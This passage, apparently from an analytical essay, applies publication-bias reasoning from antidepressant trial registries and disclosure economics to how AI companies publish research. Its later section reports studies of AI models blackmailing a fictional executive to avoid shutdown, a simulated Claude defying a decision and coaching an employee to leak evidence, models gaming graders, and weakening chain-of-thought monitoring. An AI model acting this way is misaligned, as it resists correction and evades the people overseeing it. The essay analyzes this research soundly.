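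| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 5% |

The same published record can come from a company where one result in ten is unfavorable or from one where half are. Disguised results barely change the answer in the fourth row because there are few of them, but they change it a great deal in the fifth, where a third of the papers that look favorable are really unfavorable results. The last row describes a company that withholds its best work to keep it from competitors, so its published papers would make its products look worse than they are.

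Nobody outside the AI companies knows a or s for any of them. Reports of withheld research make a low value of a more plausible, and reports of reshaped research make a high value of s more plausible, but they aren't enough to estimate either one. Reuters found three softened papers at Google, but s is a share of the unfavorable results, and nobody has counted those. Softening a paper doesn't always disguise its findings. Carlini's paper on leaked training data still reported its main finding, so it counts toward a. Google's lawyers deleted the paper's finding about copyrighted text, which is better treated as a separate, unpublished result.

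A reader can use the reports to assign probabilities to several values of a. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a is 0.9, a 30% chance that it is 0.3 and a 20% chance that it is 0.1. Weighting the first three answers in the table by these probabilities gives a true share of about 23%. If the reader then sees convincing reports and revises the probabilities to 20%, 40% and 40%, the estimate rises to 32%. The probabilities are still judgments, but stating them lets a critic dispute a specific one. A report that names a study and rests on documents should change them more than a report that does neither.

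A small number of papers adds another kind of uncertainty. If 2 of a company's 20 papers on a subject are unfavorable, q is 10%, but chance could produce that count when the underlying rate is anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.9, the true share could then be anywhere from 4% to 58%.

### A field where someone counted the hidden studies

Medicine is one of the few fields with real numbers to put into the formula. In the United States, drug companies must register a trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they intend to use it to get a drug approved. They must state in advance how they will collect and analyze the data, and afterward they submit the results, including raw data that the FDA's statisticians can check. The FDA therefore knows about these trials whether or not a journal publishes them.

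*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about each trial. When the researchers found nothing, they asked the manufacturer. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug beat a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, which the FDA considered negative or questionable, 3 were published as such, 11 were published as if they were positive, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

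The 11 disguised trials show how s works in practice. In nine, the article left out the disappointing result on the main outcome and presented another result as if it were the main one. In the other two, the article reported the disappointing result but gave it less prominence.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs, approved between 2008 and 2013.

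| | 74 older trials | 30 newer trials |
|---|---|---|
| Not positive, according to the FDA (p) | 36 of 74 (49%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Of those, published as not positive (a) | 3 of 36 (8%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Of those, published as if positive (s) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Of those, not published | 22 of 36 (61%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Positive trials published (b) | 37 of 38 (97%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
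| Share of published trials that looked unfavorable (q) | 3 of 51 (6%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Putting the older trials' rates into the formula returns a true share of 49%, but this proves nothing because the formula only rearranges the same counts. A reader with only the journals would have started from 6%. Guessing that a was 0.3, b was 0.9 and s was zero, that reader would have estimated the true share at 16%. Lowering the guess for a to 0.1 would have raised the estimate to only 36%. Even a reader who knew a and b exactly but ignored disguised trials would have reached only 42%. So values of a that might seem insulting to assume have occurred in a respectable field, and ignoring reworded results can make an estimate too low even when everything else is right.

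The drugs still showed a benefit when the hidden trials were counted, but a smaller one. Researchers measure a drug's effect as the gap between the average patient on the drug and the average patient on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. This effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published literature exaggerated the benefit by about a third. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

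Because of that variation, an estimate of one company's filter may not apply to another. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* breaks down the same 74 trials by drug and finds that the unpublished share ranged from none for two of the drugs to 67% for bupropion. It also describes the funnel plot, a common check for missing studies that graphs each study's result against its precision. If small, disappointing studies are missing, the plot usually looks lopsided. The plot of the published antidepressant trials did not, even though nearly a third of the trials were missing. Readers therefore can't rely on statistical tests of published papers to reveal a filter.

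Turner and colleagues could not tell from the counts whether companies and authors had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected them. The formula works the same way in either case, so a low value of *a* is not by itself evidence that anyone suppressed results.

The newer trials suggest that rules can help. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials publicly and report basic results. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major part in the improvement reported in the 2022 paper, but they add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of it anyway. The sample is also small, at thirty trials of four drugs, and five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone.

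Some companies still found ways around the problem. The only publication of two disappointing trials of desvenlafaxine was a paper that combined them and used a different method of handling patients who dropped out. Its combined result was statistically significant, but when Turner and colleagues combined the same trials using the FDA's figures for the main outcome, the result was not significant. The government had also left more than $5 billion in fines for missing results uncollected.

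### What AI research lacks

No public register lists the studies that AI companies carry out, so nobody can do for OpenAI or Google what Turner and colleagues did for the drug companies. That is the most important difference between the two fields, but even a complete list would be harder to use in AI than in drug research.

Drug trials are similar enough to one another that counting them makes sense. Each compares a drug with a placebo, takes months and costs a great deal. But a team at an AI company might run a dozen tests of a model in an afternoon and then spend a year on a single survey. Whether the afternoon's work counts as one study or twelve can change p as much as any filter does. The FDA also judged each antidepressant trial against an outcome the researchers had chosen beforehand. AI companies rarely commit publicly to what would count as a bad result, so outsiders have to decide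 after seeing the results.

Better reporting standards address a different problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes what developers should disclose when their system cards describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared recent system cards with this standard and found gaps in all of them. The weakest areas included example test questions and details of how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model. Filling these gaps would make it harder to pass off a bad result as a good one, which would lower s, but it would do little about a test that the company left out of the card.

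A register would address that, and *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online post, proposes one. It also raises objections. Researchers should not have to publish a dangerous result because they registered the experiment, but if they publish nothing, outsiders may guess what they found. The database would also need many researchers to take part, and each has little reason to go first. The first objection is sound for experiments on weapons or hacking, but it is hard to see how it applies to a survey of how people use a chatbot at work.

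### What silence means

Without a register, a company's silence is often the only evidence readers have. In 1981 two economists argued that silence should reveal a great deal.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted the apples and can stay silent about the number but cannot lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would earn more by announcing "at least three". By the same reasoning, buyers should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, so the seller does best to state the true number.

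In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Smith shows step by step why almost everyone ends up disclosing. Suppose students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only those with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so an employer will treat each of them as a 2.9, and everyone above that gains by revealing their average. Once they do, the remaining silent students average 2.45, and everyone above 2.45 has a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only the student with the lowest average has nothing to gain by revealing it.

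Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence. He also considered a buyer who has time for only a few of them. The salesman shows the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one shown. Anyone reading a blog post that reports five test results for a new model can reasonably make the same assumption about the results left out.

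If these arguments applied fully to AI companies, withholding research would be pointless, because readers would already assume the worst. They apply best when readers know that a result exists, as they did while they waited for Google's safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grossman's reasoning implies that they should have expected bad results until they saw it. But his argument also assumes that disclosure does a company no harm, and a company may have secrets to protect. Smith's slides show that when disclosure does harm, a company will also withhold middling results, and some good ones, if publishing them would harm it more than help it, so its silence is weaker evidence of bad results.

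The arguments fail in a more important way when readers don't know whether there is anything to reveal. Milgrom pointed out that he had assumed buyers could detect withholding, and he left the other case for later work. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, took up that case for company managers who may have news that would move the share price but contains no trade secrets. If some managers have no news and can't prove it, investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent.

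Suppose half of all students have no grades yet and cannot prove it. The unraveling then stops at about 2.83. Students with lower grades stay silent, and an employer who reasons correctly treats every silent student as a 2.83. If only one student in ten has no grades, the unraveling stops at about 2.48. The more certain the employer is that a silent student has grades to show, the fewer students benefit from hiding them.

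AI companies don't run most of the studies they could, because they lack the staff or interest, so the absence of a paper on some harm is usually weak evidence that the company found it. Similarly, an employer can infer little from a student's failure to report a grade if many students were never graded.

Real companies don't follow these models exactly. Smith notes that managers often reveal bad news voluntarily, perhaps to earn a reputation for candor or to avoid being sued for hiding it. AI companies also do this, which is why *a* is above zero.

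Readers also depart from the models. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, which they predicted accurately on average. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. People who read AI companies' papers get hardly any such feedback, because withheld studies seldom come to light, so they are probably too trusting as well. A laboratory game differs greatly from a research department, though, and journalists who cover AI may be more suspicious than the average volunteer.

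### When a report shows that a study exists

A company that has published nothing on a question gets the benefit of the doubt, because it may not have studied it. A credible report that the company did a study and never published it removes that doubt. An invented example shows how much this matters. Readers think there is a 30% chance that a tutoring chatbot makes pupils worse at working alone, and a 50% chance that its developer has finished a study of the question. They assume that any such study would get the right answer and that the developer publishes 90% of its favorable results. The developer has published nothing on this question.

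| Chance that the company publishes an unfavorable result | Chance of harm if a study may or may not exist | Chance of harm once readers know a study exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 79% |

To check the last row, imagine 1,000 such companies. Half have no study, and 150 of those 500 sell a harmful chatbot. Of the 500 with a study, 150 found harm, and 135 of those withheld the result. The other 350 found no harm, and 35 of those also published nothing. In total, 670 companies published nothing, and 285 of them (43%) sell a harmful chatbot. Among the 170 that have a study but published nothing, 135 (79%) sell a harmful chatbot.

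In the first row, the company is equally likely to publish good and bad results, so its silence about a study is no evidence of what the study found, even when everyone knows the study exists. Anyone who treats an unpublished study as damning is assuming that the company is more likely to publish good results than bad ones.

Reports can also be wrong. A reader who thinks this one is 80% likely to be right, and that there was no study if it is wrong, would add 80% of 79% to 20% of 30%, which comes to about 70%.

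The estimate also depends on how far the study got. If the developer dropped it before anyone had data, there was no result to hide, and the estimate should stay near 30%. The five projects that OpenAI reportedly dropped may be examples of this. But managers sometimes stop a project because the early signs are bad, which is what the school districts allege about Meta's pilot. The time since a study finished also matters, because many studies finished only a month ago will still be published.

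*Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's model to cases where investors learn bad news from another source. If managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, they reveal that they had been withholding it. Similarly, a newspaper report may lead an AI company to publish a mildly unfavorable study it had withheld, because readers now suspect something worse. If the company could easily publish the study and still doesn't, readers have more reason to think the result is bad.

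### When not to do the calculation

The formula can't be used if a company has published nothing about a subject, because there is no q. If the company has published ten papers and none is unfavorable, the formula gives a true share of zero however strong the filter is, which is not a credible estimate. When a quarter of all results are unfavorable but only one in ten of those is published, there is about a 70% chance that none of the first ten papers will be unfavorable. A reader who finds no unfavorable papers among ten can say that they are compatible with a fairly high share of bad results, but shouldn't estimate that share from them.

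Readers also need to agree on what "unfavorable" means. Several findings in OpenAI's paper on how people use ChatGPT could count either way. Two people can test their definition by sorting the same papers separately before they calculate anything. If they disagree on a third of the papers, q has no settled value. Combining very different studies is also a problem, because a survey of 5,000 workers and a quick test of one model would count equally.

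Evidence about one kind of research may not apply to another. The reports about OpenAI concern economics research, so they are a poor guide to how the company treats tests of its models' hacking skills, which other staff run and different laws cover. The formula also concerns the share of results in a body of work, so it can't show whether any one paper is true. A single alarming finding that a company chose to publish has to be weighed differently.

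Even when the calculation is possible, it may not settle a decision. A school choosing a chatbot might accept a 25% share of unfavorable results but not 50%. If the estimated share crosses the school's limit somewhere between a = 0.3 and a = 0.1, the decision depends on the value of a, which nobody outside the company knows, and refining the calculation won't help. The school would do better to try the chatbot with a few classes and measure the results itself.

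## Weighing published findings of AI misbehavior

AI companies often publish research in which their own models lie, cheat or harm their users. Some readers take this as proof that commercial interest doesn't control what the companies release. Saunders uses a version of this argument to contrast Anthropic with OpenAI, citing Anthropic's papers on its users' regrets and on programmers' learning. He concedes, though, that Anthropic has partly built its brand on publishing bad results.

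The argument matters most for research on misalignment, meaning an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend. Reports of withheld research have little bearing on whether a published finding of misalignment is true, but they matter a great deal in judging whether its publication is evidence that the company hides nothing.

### What companies have published against themselves

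In Anthropic's best-known simulations, from 2025, leading AI models blackmailed a fictional executive to stop him from shutting them down, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026). Aengus Lynch led that work and a follow-up that Anthropic published in July 2026. In the follow-up, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team and told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard". Claude found conflicting results in a safety test of an upcoming model and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, who decided to go ahead with the release. Claude replied that it respected the decision, but then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it coached a junior employee in leaking the evidence.

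Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to rate 1.5 million real chats with Claude for the risk that users would come away with false beliefs, or would hand over moral judgments and personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one chat in 1,000. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users gave a thumbs-up more often to chats that the software flagged as moderate or severe than to the average chat.

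In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant, which did not make them significantly faster. On a quiz afterward, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. Anthropic reported these scores on its own website. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and more than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, although Saunders describes them as junior engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

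OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) jointly studied heavy chatbot use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time on it each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and socialized less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers an analysis of more than 3 million ordinary conversations and a survey of more than 4,000 users. Very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence.

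*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research, studies models that try to score well with their grader, the automated process that rates their answers. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task. With a late version of OpenAI's o3, the copy that learned the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, and the other copy did so 9% of the time. With a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become far more sensitive to what it had learned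 about the grader.

OpenAI published another unwelcome result in November. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and 14 co-authors, 2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI has relied partly on that reasoning to argue that its systems are safe. OpenAI had dismissed one of the co-authors, Tomek Korbak, that autumn.

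These papers differ in how much they could cost the company that published them.

| Research | Could it hurt sales? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail simulations (Anthropic) | Not much | The events were fictional, and the problem affected leading models generally |
| Leaking simulation (Anthropic) | Yes | Employers may not let such an assistant read their files, though Anthropic had newer models by then |
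| User regret (Sharma and colleagues) | Yes | It concerned Claude in everyday use, and a safer Claude might please users less |
| Programmers' learning (Shen and Tamkin) | Somewhat | It could put buyers off any coding assistant, including Anthropic's |
| Heavy chatbot use (Fang and colleagues; Phang and colleagues) | Yes | It linked harm to the heaviest use of a product on sale |
| Pleasing the grader (Højmark and colleagues) | Hardly | The o3 versions had no safety training and were not the finished product |
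| Monitoring reasoning (Pachocki) | Hardly | It worries regulators more than customers |

The studies of user regret and heavy use are the best evidence of openness in this list. Publishing them could hurt sales, and because they drew on private conversations, nobody outside the companies could have produced the same results.

### Whether the findings are true

Withholding some bad results doesn't make the ones a company publishes false. Its reviewers probably checked an embarrassing paper more carefully than a flattering one. This is less reassuring when the company benefits from the alarm. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that Anthropic seems to have an incentive to call language models very dangerous, since it also presents itself as the company best placed to deal with the danger. In either case, readers have to judge the finding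 by its methods and by whether other researchers get the same result.

Selection can still exaggerate the size of a real effect. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group, so a difference had to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They found a difference of 0.74. If the true difference were 0.4, a trial of this size could reach significance only by overestimating it. But they registered their marking scheme before the experiment, so they could not adjust it afterward to get a more striking result.

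Later experiments are a better guide. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites trials with 1,222 participants in total. AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may arise partly because weaker solvers asked more often.

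*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. Students with access to AI did better on a later test without it, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and part of the gain remained a week later. Excluding students who had broken the test's rules gave estimates between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on how the researchers identified those students. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split among their programmers, whose average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how they used the assistant. The most likely reading is that AI impairs learning when it does the work and can help when it explains. But the participants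 chose how to use it, so these comparisons don't prove that their choices caused the difference.

The study of heavy chatbot use supports a narrower claim than its headlines suggest. The link between heavy use and dependence is fairly secure, because it appears in both the trial and the data from ordinary users, but neither study shows that heavy use causes loneliness. In the trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to a kind of chatbot, but people chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

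Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely see from a transcript what the user did next. They also found that risky chats became more common among the conversations users submitted as feedback, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released two new models. They could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed.

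Simulations show what a model can do, but not how often it would do so in real work. Shenk pointed out that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Anthropic noted that the events in the July follow-up were not real incidents. In its 14,000-word post, the company did not mention that the boss whom Claude defied was a version of Amodei, whose name appeared only in the transcripts. The omission may have spared the company some embarrassment, but it doesn't affect the result, and anyone who read the transcripts could find the name.

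Outsiders can repeat part of the work on graders because Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. After being trained to cheat on tests, the model shifted its behavior toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 before the training. Only OpenAI can supply the unreleased versions of o3, so readers have to trust OpenAI and Apollo for those results. Apollo's involvement helps, though it was a co-author rather than an independent checker.

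### What publication reveals about the company

Reports of suppression matter much more when a reader asks whether a self-critical paper shows that the company hides nothing. A useful tool for this question is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

Suppose a company is either open, releasing good and bad results alike, or filtering, holding back many of the bad ones. Suppose 60% of open companies would publish an alarming paper about their own models in a given year, and perhaps 30% of filtering companies would too, because the paper seemed harmless or suited their image. An open company is then twice as likely to publish such a paper. Suppose also that 50% of filtering companies would be the subject of a credible report of suppression, compared with 20% of open ones, where staff might mistake ordinary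 review for censorship. A filtering company is then 2.5 times as likely to be the subject of such a report.

Dividing 2 by 2.5 gives 0.8, so the two pieces of evidence nearly cancel. A reader who began with even odds would end with odds of 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance that the company is open. These are the results for other assumptions, again starting from even odds:

| How many times likelier the paper is from an open company | How many times likelier the report is from a filtering company | Odds that the company is open | Chance that it is open |
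|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No report | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| No paper | 2.5 | 0.4 to 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| 1.2 (the paper suits its image) | 2.5 | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |
| 4 (the paper could cost it sales) | 2.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 1.25 (the report concerns other research) | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |

These numbers are invented, because nobody has a list of companies known to be open or filtering from which to measure them. But they make it easier to see where people disagree. Saunders and Shenk could both accept the calculation and disagree only about whether Anthropic's papers belong in the row with 4 or the row with 1.2. A study of flaws in a product on sale should get a higher ratio than a simulation that gives its publisher a reputation for candor.

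Dividing one ratio by the other is also valid only if the paper and the report are independent, meaning that among companies of the same kind, one doesn't make the other more or less likely. They may not be. Suppose that when a newspaper accuses companies of suppression, the share of filtering companies that publish a self-critical paper rises from 30% to 50%, while the share of open companies stays at 60%. The paper is then only 1.2 times as probable from an open company, and the combined odds fall from 0.8 to 0.48. OpenAI's 2026 papers on graders and monitoring came out after WIRED's report about the company's economists, but research like this takes months, and nothing indicates that OpenAI published them as a reply.

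Dependence can also work in a company's favor. An open company may attract researchers who speak up and who complain publicly about minor edits that staff elsewhere would keep to themselves. A report of suppression is then weaker evidence against that company than the 2.5 figure implies.

Several papers from one company are rarely independent evidence of its openness. If one decision to let the safety team publish produced five alarming papers, the five together are little more evidence than the first alone. Treating them as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 2 each, would wrongly multiply the odds of openness by 32.

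### Whether a filter extends to misalignment research

The calculation assumes that a company filters either all of its research or none of it. Most reports of withheld or reshaped research concern economics, social effects, legal risks or comparisons with competitors' products, and a company could filter work on those subjects without interfering with its misalignment research.

As of early December 2026, a search of press reports, open letters and insiders' posts turns up no well-supported case of a company blocking a particular study of misalignment. The closest is an online discussion quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post apparently from the summer of 2025. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that he had met pushback there on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk (human extinction or a comparable disaster). Leo Gao,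 who still worked there, wrote that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to such risks. But Gao admitted to being unusually willing to ignore pressure, and had heard from trusted people that the company had probably blocked some of this work.

Adler is a named, first-hand witness, so his account deserves some weight, but he named no study and described pushback rather than a ban. Gao's account of blocked work is secondhand.

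Two departures add little evidence that companies block research. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his dealings with METR, but METR had already published its findings in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so this was not a blocked paper. Mrinank Sharma, the first author of the study of user regret, resigned from Anthropic soon after the study appeared. ABC15 reported that he found it difficult to ensure that the organization's principles guided its actions, but did not mention any research that Anthropic had stopped.

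The lack of a documented case is only modest evidence that such blocking is uncommon, because few people would know about any one study. But safety researchers have been more outspoken than most AI staff and have more contact with outside evaluators, so their silence is stronger evidence than silence from economists.

There is good reason to expect a filter to spread from one subject to others, since the same executives, lawyers and communications staff may review them all. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Fortune described Sam Altman rebuking Helen Toner over an AI safety paper. Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought control over what evaluators publish. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish about a policy problem without offering a solution. Jasmine Sun's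 sources described the same rule for economic research months later. Such a rule would especially restrict misalignment research, which often identifies problems that nobody can yet solve.

But misalignment researchers may work under different rules. OpenAI's alignment blog has a section for reports of misalignment. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* carried a report that judged the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not fully negligible". According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a senior Anthropic researcher said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The post also cites a former OpenAI employee, who said that the company's Superalignment team, since disbanded, had mostly been free to publish. Both accounts are unnamed employees'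 impressions of their own workplaces.

Outside co-authors give misalignment research some further protection. Staff from Apollo, MIT and the University of Toronto co-wrote the papers in this record, and a company would find it harder to stop such a paper quietly. Companies also have their own reasons to publish warnings, which can persuade governments to act and help recruit people who care about safety.

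If companies do filter safety research, they may be hiding good news as well as bad. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that a developer might keep a successful safety technique secret to sell itself as the only safe choice or, if the technique is expensive, to keep critics from asking why it isn't using it. Withholding solutions would make misalignment look harder to fix than it is. The post also says that most unpublished work probably has an innocent explanation, such as lack of time or a worry that future models might learn to misbehave from reading papers about misbehavior.

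The evidence therefore supports only a small adjustment from one subject to another. A credible report about OpenAI's economists should make a reader slightly more suspicious of the company's record on misalignment, as in the table's last row, where the ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.25. The ratio should drop less if the report blames an executive who approves all research, and more if it blames a lawyer's concern about one kind of data.

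Reports about one company should count for even less as evidence against another. Google's edits in 2020 show that a large AI developer was willing to soften unwelcome papers, but different people make the decisions at Anthropic in 2026. Saunders argues that the incentives are similar across the industry, because policymakers and investors prefer a company with a tidy proposal to one with an ambiguous finding. Similar incentives would be a reason to look for the same behavior at other companies, but they wouldn't show that it has occurred.

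Saunders's comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI leaves out OpenAI's research with MIT, which resembles Anthropic's study of user regret and came out ten months earlier. Because that research was published before WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had become more guarded, it can't show how the company behaves now. The 2026 papers on graders and monitoring can show this, but only for misalignment research. Anthropic did not volunteer everything. Saunders notes that an internal survey of its employees was leaked in April 2026.
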